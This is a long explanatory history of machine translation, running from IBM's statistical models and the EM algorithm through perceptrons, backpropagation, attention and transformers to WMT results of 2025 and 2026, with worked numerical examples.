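The translation model cannot distinguish the first two candidates, because they contain the same words, and the language model gives "the white house" a higher probability than either. Only the product of the two models' probabilities ranks the right candidate first. This is also why the group didn't estimate P(e | f) directly. A single model would have had to get both the meaning and the English word order right, whereas a crude translation model could ignore word order because the language model handled it.

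The language model was surprisingly good at putting words in order. In *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990) scrambled English sentences of up to ten words and had a trigram model choose the most probable order. It restored 24 of 38 sentences exactly, and another eight had a different order but the same meaning. The other six were garbage, such as "In our missions research organization has two". The researchers expected far worse results on longer sentences.

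For the translation model they needed a large amount of text in both languages. They used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, known as Hansard, which by law must appear in English and French. IBM obtained about 100 million words in English with the corresponding French, and a program matched some three million pairs of sentences by comparing their lengths. About 99% of the pairs were translations of each other.

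### Learning from two phrases

The examples were pairs of English and French sentences in which nobody had marked which words corresponded. With the words marked, a program could have counted how often "the" became "la" to estimate the probability of that translation. It could also have used such probabilities to work out which words probably corresponded, but it started with neither. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm starts with guessed probabilities, uses them to link the words, counts the links to get better probabilities, and repeats.

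IBM's Model 1, the simplest of the five models in the 1993 paper, shows how it works. Model 1 treats a French sentence of m words as if it came from an English sentence of l words as follows. For each French position, pick one of the English words, all equally likely, and then pick a French word according to the probability t(f | e) that e yields f. Each English sentence also contains an invisible "empty word", numbered 0, which accounts for French words with no English source. Adding up over all the ways of linking the words gives

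P(f | e) = ε / (l + 1)^m × the product, over every French word f_j, of [t(f_j | e_0) + t(f_j | e_1) + ... + t(f_j | e_l)]

where ε is a constant for the length of the French sentence.

Suppose the whole corpus is "the house" with "la maison" and "the flower" with "la fleur". To keep the arithmetic short, leave out the empty word. There are three French words, so every t starts at 1/3. The first round has three steps:

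1. Share out each French word among the English words beside it, in proportion to t. In the first pair, "la" could come from "the" or "house". Both have 1/3, so each gets half of it. "Maison" divides the same way, and so do "la" and "fleur" in the second pair.
2. Add up the shares. "The" has 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 for "la", 1/2 for "maison" and 1/2 for "fleur", which makes 2.
3. Divide by the total. The new t(la | the) is 1/2, and t(maison | the) and t(fleur | the) are 1/4 each. "House" has 1/2 for "la" and 1/2 for "maison".

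In the second round "la" still divides equally, because "the", "house" and "flower" each yield it with probability 1/2. But "maison" now has probability 1/4 from "the" and 1/2 from "house", so "the" gets one third of it and "house" gets two thirds. "Fleur" divides the same way between "the" and "flower". The shares of "the" are now 1 for "la" and 1/3 each for "maison" and "fleur", a total of 5/3, so the probability that "the" yields "la" rises to 1 divided by 5/3, or 3/5.

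| After round | t(la \| the) | t(maison \| the) | t(la \| house) | t(maison \| house) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3/5 | 1/5 | 3/7 | 4/7 |
| 3 | 9/13 | 2/13 | 9/25 | 16/25 |

With more rounds, t(la | the) and t(maison | house) both approach 1. The first pair alone can't show which words match, since "la maison" and "the house" are equally consistent with "the" meaning "maison". The second pair makes "the" the better source for "la", which leaves "maison" for "house". The IBM group proved that for Model 1 the rounds always lead to the same best fit, whatever the starting values, as long as none is zero.

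A French sentence and an English sentence of twenty words each, plus the empty word, have 21^20 possible linkings, or about 3 × 10^26. But the formula for Model 1 multiplies sums together, so the program needs only 21 × 20 = 420 values of t. Parsers reduced computation in a similar way by storing each phrase once.

### Forty-eight per cent

The IBM group did not know that trick when it published its first results in 1990, so it had to limit the vocabulary. In one experiment it took the 9,000 most common words of each language and estimated 81 million probabilities from 40,000 pairs of sentences, or about 800,000 words of each language. The starting values contained almost no information about either language, but the program learned that "the" yields "le" with probability 0.61 and "la" with 0.18, and that "not" usually yields two words, "ne" and "pas". It translated "hear" as "bravo" with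 probability 0.992, because English-speaking members of parliament shout "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking members shout "Bravo!" It also learned that one of the two "hears" usually yields nothing.

The group used these 40,000 pairs only to see what the program would learn about words, though accounts of the work, Hirst's among them, often give them as the training data for the translation system. That system had a smaller vocabulary, of 1,000 English and 1,700 French words, and learned from 117,000 pairs made up entirely of those words. Its language model was a bigram model trained on 12 million words of English. There were far too many possible English sentences to try them all, so the program built them up a word or so at a time and extended the most promising ones.

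The group tested it on 73 new French sentences from Hansard:

| Result | Sentences | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the official translation | 4 | 5% |
| Same meaning, other words | 18 | 25% |
| A legitimate translation with a different meaning | 13 | 18% |
| Sensible English, but not a translation | 11 | 15% |
| Ungrammatical | 27 | 37% |

Brown and colleagues counted the first three rows, 48% of the translations, as reasonable. That is generous, since their example for the third row turns "J'ai reçu cette demande en effet" into "I have received this request in effect", though "en effet" means "indeed". They also reported that correcting the output took 776 keystrokes, about 60% fewer than the 1,916 that typing the official translations from scratch would have taken. Keystroke counts don't measure the time an editor spends reading and thinking, and ALPAC's 23 translators had been no faster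 at correcting machine output than at translating. Brown and colleagues called the 1,000-word task very simple.

Still, the system had no dictionary or grammar except what it had learned by counting, and IBM had trained the translation model on only about 1% of its paired sentences.

### The five models

For the 1993 paper, the IBM group used far more of the data, taking 1,778,620 pairs in which neither sentence was longer than 30 words. The vocabularies contained 42,005 English and 58,016 French words. These vocabularies allow 2.4 billion values of t, but only about 1% of the possible word pairs occurred in a matching pair of sentences. After 12 rounds, 1.66 million values were still large enough to keep, about 39 French words for each English one. The training program needed less than 100 megabytes of memory, which an ordinary workstation of the time could provide.

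Model 1 ignores word order, so the group added four more models:

| Model | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 2 | The chance of a link depends on the positions of the two words and the lengths of the sentences |
| 3 | Each English word has its own probabilities of yielding no French word, one, two or more |
| 4 | French words that come from one English word tend to stay together, and the placing of a word depends on its class and on the word before |
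| 5 | Two French words can no longer land in the same position, which Models 3 and 4 allowed |

Each model supplied the starting values for a later one, because the complicated models could easily settle on a poor solution if they started from an arbitrary guess. Model 4 grouped the words of each language into 50 classes, which a program had found automatically. It was given no rule that French reverses the English order in "government's development", but it learned that "développement" is likely to come just before the French for "government's" (probability 0.80) and unlikely to come just after it (0.02).

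The models also matched some phrases that a dictionary would not list. They connected "starred", in a sentence about starred questions, with "marquées d'un astérisque". They also connected "farmers" with "les agriculteurs", because French uses an article where English often doesn't. The program's only hand-written language rules divided the text into words and sentences.

### Tests against commercial systems

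In 1986 Charles Wayne started a speech programme at DARPA in which all the groups trained on the same data and took the same automatically scored test. Liberman credits this arrangement with persuading sceptics that the money was not going on glamour and deceit, Pierce's old complaint. It also showed slow progress clearly enough to keep funds coming. DARPA then extended regular testing to translation, which was harder to score because a sentence has many good translations.

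DARPA funded three experimental translation systems, Candide, Pangloss and Lingstat. IBM's Candide, described in *The Candide System for Machine Translation* (Berger, Brown and colleagues, 1994), translated French into English. Pangloss was mostly rule-based. White, O'Connell and Carlson (1993), in *Evaluation of Machine Translation*, note that the systems differed radically in their languages, theories and intended users. In 1992 the evaluators used a comprehension test and a panel that judged quality. For 1993 they switched to scores for adequacy (how much of the original's information comes through) and fluency (how well the result reads as English).

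Between July 1992 and July 1993, Candide's fluency rose from 0.51 to 0.58 and its adequacy from 0.58 to 0.67, on scales from 0 to 1. Human translators scored about 0.84. People who corrected Candide's drafts did as well as people who translated without it, in 62.5% of the time, a better result for post-editing than ALPAC had found. By 1994 the evaluators were also testing 13 production systems, including SYSTRAN. Hajič, in *Linguistics Meets Exact Sciences*, summarises the decade's evaluations as showing about 60% quality for both the statistical systems and the best commercial ones.

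A draw was a good result for the statistical side. IBM had worked on translation for only a few years, while SYSTRAN's developers had been expanding its dictionaries and rules since the 1960s. But French and English were the most favourable pair of languages IBM could have chosen, because of Hansard, and the statistical method had no data to learn from for a language without a large translated corpus. The commercial systems were also harder to displace than one would expect from the scores. In the early 2000s, Hajič wrote that statistical research systems had overtaken general-purpose translators but that nobody had yet turned one into a successful product.

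Candide also came to use some linguistics. In 1992 the group reported large improvements from adding simple knowledge about word forms. Other researchers at the conference had been using such knowledge for years, and Hirst recalls that they were not pleased to hear it announced as an advance.

### Probabilities on grammar rules

Probabilities could also rank the dozens of structures that parsers of the 1960s had found for a sentence but had no way to choose between. A probabilistic context-free grammar gives each rule of an ordinary context-free grammar a probability, which is the share of cases in which the rule's category expands that way. The probability of a structure is the product of the probabilities of the rules that build it. James Horning had used such grammars in 1969 to prove that a learner could find a grammar from examples, but few people who wrote grammars for computers saw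 a use for the probabilities. In the late 1970s Liberman suggested to Kenneth Church, then a student at MIT, that he put probabilities on his rules for the sounds of English. Church answered with a saying of one of his professors: "If you need to count higher than one, you've made a mistake." He later became a leading advocate of statistical methods.

The best source of these numbers is a treebank, a corpus in which people have marked the structure of every sentence. Jelinek's group at IBM wanted to replace its "crude" trigrams with something closer to grammar, so in 1987 it commissioned a treebank from the University of Lancaster in England. The group cared more about quantity than quality. By Jelinek's account, local housewives did the work under a high-school drop-out, and IBM expected their mistakes to cancel out. Most researchers came to use the Penn Treebank, which Mitchell Marcus and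 colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania released in the early 1990s. Its best-known part is about a million words from the *Wall Street Journal*.

"I saw the man in the park with a telescope" has five structures under the seven-rule grammar for that sentence. All five use the same rules except where they attach the two prepositional phrases. Suppose a treebank contains 10,000 verb phrases, of which 3,000 have the form VP → VP PP, and 20,000 noun phrases, of which 4,000 have the form NP → NP PP. The rules then have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and the structures compare like this:

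| Meaning | Rules that attach the phrases | Product | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man was in the park and had a telescope | noun, noun | 0.04 | 14% |
| The man was in a park that has a telescope | noun, noun | 0.04 | 14% |
| I saw him, in a park that has a telescope | verb, noun | 0.06 | 21% |
| I used a telescope to see a man who was in the park | noun, verb | 0.06 | 21% |
| I used a telescope, and this happened in the park | verb, verb | 0.09 | 31% |

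The parser picks the last, which is at least sensible. It can do so without listing all five, by keeping only the most probable structure for each category in each cell of its table. The same method can handle a sentence with 58,786 structures.

But the grammar would make the same choice if the sentence ended "with a beard", because none of its probabilities depend on the words "telescope" or "beard". Later parsers improved greatly by attaching the main word of each phrase to the rules, so that "saw ... with a telescope" and "man with a beard" each had their own probabilities. By about 2001, the best English parsers scored 92% to 94% on a measure of how well their phrases matched those in the treebank, according to Hajič. For Czech, which had much less training data, the best published figure was 80%, on a different measure.

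A parser of this kind is both rule-based and statistical, because explicit rules build the structures and counts choose among them. It even learns its rules from the trees, though people drew the trees and chose the categories. Even a bigram model is a very large finite-state grammar. Harpy had rules without probabilities between words, and Dragon had both. The choice between rules and statistics is therefore a matter of degree, and much of the disagreement was about who should supply the knowledge and in what form. The IBM group wrote in 1993 that it intended to bring linguistics inside "a secure probabilistic framework", not to ignore or replace it.

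### Similar words and distant words

The IBM models treated every distinct string of letters as a separate word, so the program did not connect "eat", "ate" and "eaten". The problem was worse in French. The verb "manger" (to eat) has 39 forms, of which only 13 occurred in nearly 29 million words of French. Even "parler" (to speak), which one would expect to be common in parliamentary debates, appeared in only 28 of its 39 forms. The program could not connect a missing form such as "parlassions" with "speak".

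Rules for word endings could fix this, and the group expected them to halve the French vocabulary, but they couldn't help with words related only in meaning, such as "ruby" and "red". Model 4's word classes helped a little by letting the program place an unfamiliar adjective as it placed other adjectives, but the translation still had to come from that word's own counts. Using the parts of speech of the preceding words didn't improve the language model's predictions, though Jelinek's group had hoped it would. More elaborate ways of grouping contexts gave some improvement, but Jelinek thought it too small to justify the complication, especially once the Internet made so much more text available.

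The five models also had trouble with phrases, because each French word could come from at most one English word. "Will give" could not jointly yield "donnerai", so the program linked "donnerai" to "give" and left "will" with nothing. In "The poor don't have any money", the last four words together yield "sont démunis". The group wanted to add such phrases, but its vocabulary allowed 1.7 billion combinations of two words and 74 trillion of three. Statistical systems of the 2000s stored phrases that appeared in their training text, but each phrase was still a separate entry with its own counts.

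The models were also poor at connecting words that stood far apart. In Hansard, the French for "It seems to me that he is nodding" is "Il me semble faire signe que oui", and Brown and colleagues think "il" should be connected with "he". Model 1, which ignores word position, makes that connection, but the later models connect "il" with "It" because "he" is too far away. The language model had the same weakness because it predicted each word from only the one or two before it.

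## How neural networks lost support and then replaced statistical models

Neural networks eventually overcame the trouble that IBM's translation models had with similar words and with words that were far apart. Neural networks were thirty years old when IBM started working on translation in 1987, but most researchers had abandoned them.

### Rosenblatt's perceptron

In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, announced the perceptron. The machine could only learn to sort simple patterns into classes, but the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy, which paid for the work, expected it one day to walk, talk, write and be conscious of its existence.

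In its simplest form, a perceptron has one layer of adjustable connections. It multiplies each input x by the strength, or weight, w of its connection, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold θ:

output = 1 if w1x1 + w2x2 + ... > θ, and otherwise 0

Training changes the weights only when the output is wrong. If the output should have been 1, the procedure raises the weights of the inputs that were on and lowers the threshold. If it should have been 0, the procedure does the opposite. Rosenblatt and others proved that if some set of weights gives the right output for every example, this procedure will find one after a finite number of corrections.

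For some simple tasks no such weights exist. The best known is "exclusive or", where the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Checking agreement between subject and verb is a task of this kind. Let x1 be 1 if the subject is plural and x2 be 1 if the verb is plural. A perceptron that outputs 1 for every agreement error has to meet four conditions:

- "The key is" (0, 0) has no error, so 0 ≤ θ.
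- "The keys is" (1, 0) has an error, so w1 > θ.
- "The key are" (0, 1) has an error, so w2 > θ.
- "The keys are" (1, 1) has no error, so w1 + w2 ≤ θ.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w1 + w2 > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w1 + w2 > θ, which contradicts the last condition. Training therefore cannot find weights that satisfy all the conditions.

Adding a layer of two units between the inputs and the output solves the problem. One unit fires if at least one input is on, and the other fires only if both are. The output unit has a weight of 1 for the first, a weight of −1 for the second, and a threshold of 0.5, so it fires when exactly one input is on. Units in the middle are called hidden units. A person can set all the weights by hand, but Rosenblatt's procedure can't learn those of the hidden units, because it requires the right output for each unit it corrects,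 and the examples give that only for the output unit.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what perceptrons can compute. Its results were more general than the exclusive-or problem, to which retellings often reduce it. Minsky and Papert's perceptrons had a first layer of fixed detectors, each examining some of the points in a picture, and one layer of adjustable weights above them. A detector that examines two points can compute exclusive or by itself, so they asked how many points a detector must examine as the picture gets bigger.

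Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can decide whether the number of black points in a picture is odd only if at least one of its detectors examines every point. This task is called parity, and for two points it is the same as exclusive or. They also proved that no fixed limit on the number of points per detector would let a perceptron decide, for pictures of every size, whether a figure is all in one piece. Perceptrons had been attractive because they combined many small, local pieces of evidence, but such evidence was not enough for these tasks.

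The proofs did not cover networks with several layers of adjustable weights. McCulloch and Pitts had already shown in 1943 that layered networks could compute any logical function. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgment" about training such networks, which was that the extension to more layers was "sterile". They called confirming or rejecting this judgment an important research problem.

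### How the book became a verdict

Many people nevertheless took the book as proof that neural networks were a dead end. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argues that the researchers involved could interpret the results in several ways, and could as easily have concluded that the field should work on layered networks. In his account, the harsher interpretation became official because symbolic AI was then establishing itself as an institution, with its own funding and authorities, and the belief that neural networks had failed helped to justify it. When neural networks revived in the late 1980s, their supporters rewrote the official history.

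Textbooks support his account. Haigh's column in Communications of the ACM describes the main AI textbooks of the 1970s and early 1980s as entirely symbolic. The most widely used, by Patrick Winston of MIT, never mentioned neural networks, although Winston specialised in learning and vision. Elaine Rich dismissed them in two sentences of her 1983 textbook, saying that no attempt to start from a random network had succeeded. Students who relied on these books would have learned that the question was settled, without having seen any of the proofs.

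But the book did not stop AI research. The AI community grew through the 1970s, so Triple Ampersand (2020) can't be right in repeating the common view that the book led to an "AI winter" with no AI research for a decade and a half. Neural network research did decline, but the decline had begun before 1969. A group at the Stanford Research Institute had already moved from perceptrons to a robot that planned with symbols, and Bernard Widrow at Stanford University had turned to adaptive filters for electronic signals. Nobody had a good way to train hidden units, but Olazaran's account better explains why so few people kept looking for one.

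### Backpropagation

Backpropagation was the method that eventually worked. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish mathematician, published the underlying calculation in 1970, and Paul Werbos described its use for neural networks in his 1974 Harvard thesis. The method became widely known in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in *Nature* that hidden units trained this way learned useful features by themselves.

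The method needs units whose output rises smoothly as their input rises. A perceptron's output jumps from 0 to 1, so a small change in a weight usually has no effect, and the program can't tell which direction would help. With smooth units, training on one example has three steps:

1. The network calculates its output, layer by layer, and the program measures the error.
2. Working backwards, the program calculates an error signal δ for each unit, which is how fast the error would grow if the unit's total input grew. For an output unit, δ comes from comparing the output with the right answer. For a hidden unit j, it comes from the units that j feeds:

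   δ_j = f′_j × (w_j1 δ_1 + w_j2 δ_2 + ...)

Here w_j1 is the weight of the connection from j to the first of these units, δ_1 is that unit's error signal, and f′_j is how strongly j's output responds to its input. The program then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The change is proportional to the signal that passed along the connection and to the δ of the unit that received it.

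A hidden unit's error signal, δ, depends on the error signals of the units it feeds. Suppose a hidden unit feeds two output units through weights of 2 and −1, their error signals are 0.3 and 0.1, and f′ is 0.25. Then δ is 0.25 × (2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1) = 0.125. Because δ is positive, the program will weaken the connections that turned the unit on.

The calculation is also efficient, because one backward pass gives the correction for every weight and takes about as much computation as one forward pass. Changing one weight at a time and rerunning the network to see whether the error fell would take a million runs for each example in a network with a million weights.

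The perceptron learning rule is guaranteed to find weights that solve a problem if such weights exist, but backpropagation can settle on worse ones. In an epilogue to the 1988 edition of their book, Minsky and Papert argued that backpropagation's success on small problems did not show that it would work on large ones. Their doubt was reasonable at the time, and only experiments with much larger networks could settle it.

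### The English past tense

Neural networks came into conflict with rule-based linguistics in 1986, over the English past tense. Children often say "went" at first, later say "goed", and then return to "went". The usual explanation was that the child memorises some verbs, discovers the rule "add -ed", applies it too widely, and then learns the exceptions. Rumelhart and James McClelland built a network that went through similar stages without containing a rule.

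Rumelhart and McClelland's network had 460 input units and 460 output units, connected by a single layer of adjustable weights with no hidden units. They trained it with a version of Rosenblatt's procedure. They represented each word as overlapping triples of sounds, so "came" became "start-k-ay", "k-ay-m" and "ay-m-end". The network first learned ten common verbs, eight of them irregular. They then added 410 more, of which 334 were regular. The network started putting regular endings on irregular verbs, but later returned to producing the correct forms. On 86 new verbs, it got 92% of the sound features right for regular verbs and 84% for irregular ones.

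In 1988 the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince published a detailed critique in the journal *Cognition*. These were their main objections:

- **The encoding loses information.** In Oykangand, an Australian language, "algal" means straight and "algalgal" means ramrod straight. They contain exactly the same triples, so the network could not tell them apart. It would also find nothing in common between "slit" and "silt". This was fatal to the triples, though other networks did not have to use them.
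- **It gets many regular verbs wrong.** Scoring by features hid this. Of the 72 new regular verbs, the network failed on about a third, giving "membled" as the past of "mail" and no answer at all for "jump". A child who had learned the rule would have no trouble with either.
- **The training caused the stages.** Going from ten verbs to 420 in one step took the number of regular verbs from two to 336. Transcripts of children's speech showed no such flood of regular verbs at the time when errors like "goed" begin.
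- **It knows only sounds.** "Ring" and "wring" sound the same, but their past tenses are "rang" and "wrung". Any network that receives only sounds will have this problem, and one that also receives meaning or context need not.
- **It ignores where a verb comes from.** A baseball batter "flied out" and did not "fly out" in the ordinary sense, because this verb comes from the noun "fly", and verbs made from nouns take the regular ending whatever they sound like. Pinker and Prince took this as evidence that speakers have a rule that applies to the category "verb". It was probably their best argument for rules.
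- **It could learn impossible languages.** The network could learn to form a past tense by reversing the sounds of the verb about as easily as by keeping them in order, and no human language does that. So even a network that succeeded would not explain why languages have the past tenses they have.

Pinker later proposed a compromise in which speakers store irregular verbs in a memory that works by association, much like a network, and produce regular ones by rule. Other researchers built networks with hidden units and gave them verbs more gradually, which removed some of the objections. Nobody settled the dispute in the 1990s, and it had little effect on engineers, who were then adopting statistical models based on counts.

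### Word vectors

Engineers needed a better way to handle word sequences that did not appear in their training text. Yoshua Bengio and three colleagues at the University of Montreal proposed one in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (2003). They wanted training on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" to raise the probability their model gave to "A dog was running in a room". An n-gram model can't do this because the two sentences share hardly any words.

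Their network looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each preceding word. It passes these vectors through a hidden layer, scores every word in the vocabulary as a possible next word, and converts the scores into probabilities. Backpropagation adjusts the vectors along with the weights.

Suppose a text contains "red slippers", "red ring", "ruby ring", "red glow" and "ruby glow", but not "ruby slippers". Each time the network has to predict "ring" or "glow", training pushes the vectors for "red" and "ruby" in the same direction, so they end up close together. In a simplified example with invented vectors of two numbers, no hidden layer and only two possible next words, the score for "slippers" might be 3 times the first number minus the second, and the score for "quickly" the same with the sign reversed. The network raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result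 by their total.

| Previous word | Times followed by "slippers" | Vector | Score for "slippers" | Score for "quickly" | Network's probability of "slippers" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 50 | (0.9, 0.1) | 2.6 | −2.6 | 99.5% |
| ruby | 0 | (0.8, 0.3) | 2.1 | −2.1 | 98.5% |
| ran | 0 | (−0.7, 0.6) | −2.7 | 2.7 | 0.4% |

The counts give "ruby slippers" and "ran slippers" the same zero. The network separates them because "ruby" has a vector like that of "red".

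Bengio's network, with its predictions mixed with those of a trigram model, reached a perplexity of 109 on about 14 million words of news, compared with 117 for the best n-gram model. On a corpus of about a million words, the figures were 252 and 312. The gain was larger on the smaller corpus, as one would expect if the network's advantage came from sharing evidence between words. But training on the news took about three weeks on 40 processors, and the network still used at most five preceding words.

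### Reading a whole sentence

Recurrent networks remove the fixed window. After each word, they combine the new word's vector with the network's state, a list of numbers that summarises all the earlier words. The state can in principle record that the subject was plural until the verb arrives, but this is hard to learn because backpropagation has to carry the error signal back through every intervening word. If each step multiplies the signal by 0.8, only 7% of it remains after twelve words. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber addressed this in 1997 with the long short-term memory, or LSTM, which has extra units that let the network carry part of its state forward almost unchanged. The network that Linzen and colleagues tested on agreement was an LSTM.

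In 2014 Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le of Google used two LSTMs, an encoder and a decoder, to translate from English into French. The encoder reads the English sentence. The decoder starts from the encoder's final state and writes the French one word at a time, taking into account what it has already written. Training adjusts both to make the human translations in the corpus more probable.

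The IBM models linked words one by one, which caused trouble with phrases such as "will give". The encoder-decoder has no such links, so the translation can differ from the original in the number and order of its words. It also directly estimates the probability of the translation given the original, without the separate language model that IBM had needed.

Five such networks together scored 34.8 on BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one. An ordinary statistical system scored 33.3 on the same test, and the best statistical system scored 37.0. The networks still had trouble connecting words that were far apart. Feeding in the English sentence backwards raised a single network's score from 26.2 to 30.6, because it put the first English words close to the first French ones.

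Encoder-decoders also reopened the past-tense debate. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell reported that an encoder-decoder trained on verbs sound by sound learned almost all of them and handled new regular verbs well, which answered the objections about triples and failures like "membled". The next year Maria Corkery and two colleagues at the University of Edinburgh compared such networks with people's judgements of invented verbs. The networks' results varied with their random starting weights and matched the human judgements less well than those of an older rule-based model.

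### Attention

The encoder had to pack every sentence into a state of the same size, and quality fell as sentences got longer. Also in 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio addressed this with an encoder that keeps a vector for every word of the original sentence. Before writing each word, the decoder scores how relevant each vector is, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weighted average of the vectors.

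Suppose the decoder is translating "la maison bleue" and is about to write "blue". If it gives the three French words scores of 0.5, 1 and 3, the weights are 0.07, 0.11 and 0.82, so it relies mostly on "bleue". For the next word, "house", the scores change and most of the weight moves to "maison". These weights serve the same purpose as IBM's word links, and like the shares in the EM algorithm, they can be divided among several words. But a network computes them from the whole context, so a word's links can differ from one sentence to the next.

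On the English-French test, attention raised the BLEU score from 17.8 to 26.8 for networks trained on the same text. The statistical system scored 33.3. Much of the gap came from the networks' vocabulary, which was limited to 30,000 words in each language. On sentences without unknown words, a network with attention that was trained for longer scored 36.2, against 35.6 for the statistical system.

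Rico Sennrich, Barry Haddow and Alexandra Birch at Edinburgh largely fixed the vocabulary problem by splitting rare words into frequent pieces. Even if "parlassions" never appears in the training data, "parl" and "assions" may appear many times. They also found a way to train on text in only one language, which had always been the strength of the statistical language model. They had a system translate target-language text back into the source language and added the resulting sentence pairs to the training data.

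### 2014 to 2016

Since 2006, researchers have compared translation systems every year at WMT, which began as a workshop on statistical machine translation. The organisers provide new texts to translate and shared training data. In 2015 the University of Montreal entered a purely neural system, which was competitive with the statistical ones. In 2016 Edinburgh entered neural systems for eight directions of translation. In seven of them, human judges ranked Edinburgh's system first or tied for first among those that used only the shared data. The workshop became a conference that year and dropped "statistical" from its name.

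Luisa Bentivogli and colleagues in Italy studied what had improved by examining professional translators' corrections to machine translations of English talks into German. The neural system's output needed 26% less correction than that of the best statistical system. It had 19% fewer errors in word forms, 50% fewer in word order, and 70% fewer in verb placement, which is difficult because German often puts verbs at the end of the clause. Yngve had wanted a full grammar of German to handle this problem. The neural system's lead shrank on the longest sentences.

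In September 2016 Google reported that its neural system made about 60% fewer errors than its statistical one on simple, isolated sentences. In November it switched Google Translate to neural networks for eight language pairs. The best systems had moved from count-based models to neural networks in about two years.

### The transformer

Recurrent networks are slow to train because they have to finish one word before starting the next, while modern chips get their speed from doing many calculations at once. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, removed the recurrence and kept the attention mechanism.

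The transformer updates every word's vector at the same time. For each word, it scores the relevance of every other word in the sentence, then updates the word's vector with an average of the others' vectors, weighted by those scores. Several layers repeat this process, called attention. When predicting "are" in "the keys to the old oak cabinet are", the network can draw on "keys" in one step, however many words separate them. Attention by itself ignores word order, so the network adds a code for each word's position to that word's vector.

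The transformer scored 28.4 BLEU on the WMT 2014 English-German translation test, two points more than the previous best, after three and a half days of training on eight chips. Most of today's language models are transformers that have no separate encoder and learn only to predict the next piece of a text. Such models can translate, although nobody built them to, because the internet text they are trained on contains many languages and some translations.

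### WMT in 2025 and 2026

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that all but one of the outside teams in the competition used large language models. Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the other systems in 14 language pairs. SYSTRAN, whose first program grew out of the Georgetown project, entered an adapted language model. Its best result was between 13th and 16th place, for English to Japanese.

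Professional annotators also judged human translations without being told which they were, and placed them in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. This does not mean that machines now beat good translators. The human versions were commissioned from several agencies, and Tom Kocmi, one of the organisers, told a podcast by the translation-industry outlet Slator that claims of human parity are unreliable. He noted that the translators were tired, short of time and not allowed to start from machine output. For English to Icelandic, a language with little text, the human version was 20 points ahead of Gemini. Even the best systems had trouble with unusual spelling, technical terms and grammatical gender.

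Automatic scoring has become a problem because it can disagree sharply with human judgment. In 2025 a system from the Chinese company Tencent came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, yet human judges placed it well below the leaders. This is a reason for caution about the 2026 figures below, which come from Tencent's translation team. *Hy-MT3* (2026) reports the scores, from 0 to 100, that AI models gave to translations of the WMT26 texts in 20 language pairs.

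| System | Average of two judges, by DeepSeek and Qwen | Judge by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.6 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 91.3 | 83.5 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol (OpenAI) | 89.5 | 81.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 89.2 | 81.3 |
| Gemini-4-Argon (Google) | 87.1 | 79.2 |
| Hy-MT3, largest version (Tencent) | 85.6 | 81.1 |
| Microsoft Translator | 66.5 | 67.0 |
| iFlytek Translator | 60.3 | 59.2 |

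The order of the leaders means little. DeepSeek and Qwen models were the judges for the first column and also took its top two places, and all six leaders score within about four points of one another under the OpenAI judge. They lead the commercial translation services by more than 12 points whichever judge is used.

Human scores are also an imperfect measure of translation quality. Tencent's team had ten annotators with English degrees score the same Chinese-English translations, and their scores for a given translation typically differed by about 16 points. Results also depend on the texts being translated. *North Small Translate* (2026), from Cohere, describes an older test, WMT24++, as mostly "solved" and much easier than WMT26.

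Bar-Hillel wanted machines to write drafts for people to correct, and one WMT26 result favors that approach. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, ranked the entries with an automatic judge. Human translations made by post-editing had the best average rank of any entry, 1.3, while those people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. The judge may rank translations higher when their wording resembles a machine's, and its designers leave that question to the human evaluation.

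Rule-based translation has not quite disappeared. Alongside dozens of language models, the WMT26 programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page lists an Apertium system for Northern Sámi and English. Its developer built it by combining existing dictionaries and rules.

### Data, hardware and ideas

Data alone can't explain why neural systems overtook statistical ones in 2016, because at WMT both kinds trained largely on the same text. But which kind did better depended on how much text they had. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017), Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles trained both kinds on growing portions of an English-Spanish corpus. With 0.4 million words, the neural system scored 1.6 on BLEU and the statistical one 16.4. With 24 million words, the neural system was slightly ahead, 25.7 to 24.7, and with the full 386 million it led 31.1 to 28.4.

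IBM had nearly 29 million words of French in the early 1990s, so it may already have had about enough text for neural translation, but it didn't have the computing power. Two Spanish researchers, Ramón Ñeco and Mikel Forcada, described something close to an encoder-decoder in 1997 but could only try it on very small problems. Sutskever's networks of 2014 had 384 million weights each and took about ten days to train on eight graphics processors, chips developed for video games that perform the same operation on many numbers at once. Computing power had been a problem since the perceptron. A reader commenting on the forum post *the perceptron controversy* argues that early computers saved money by reusing one small calculating circuit for everything, whereas a network needs many connections working in parallel. If that is right, neural networks would have struggled in the 1970s whatever Minsky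 and Papert had written.

Neural networks needed new ideas as well as faster chips. Attention raised a translation model's BLEU score by nine points with the same training data. The smaller version of the transformer scored 27.3 on the English-German test, compared with 24.6 for a single copy of Google's 2016 recurrent system, which needed about seven times as much computation to train.

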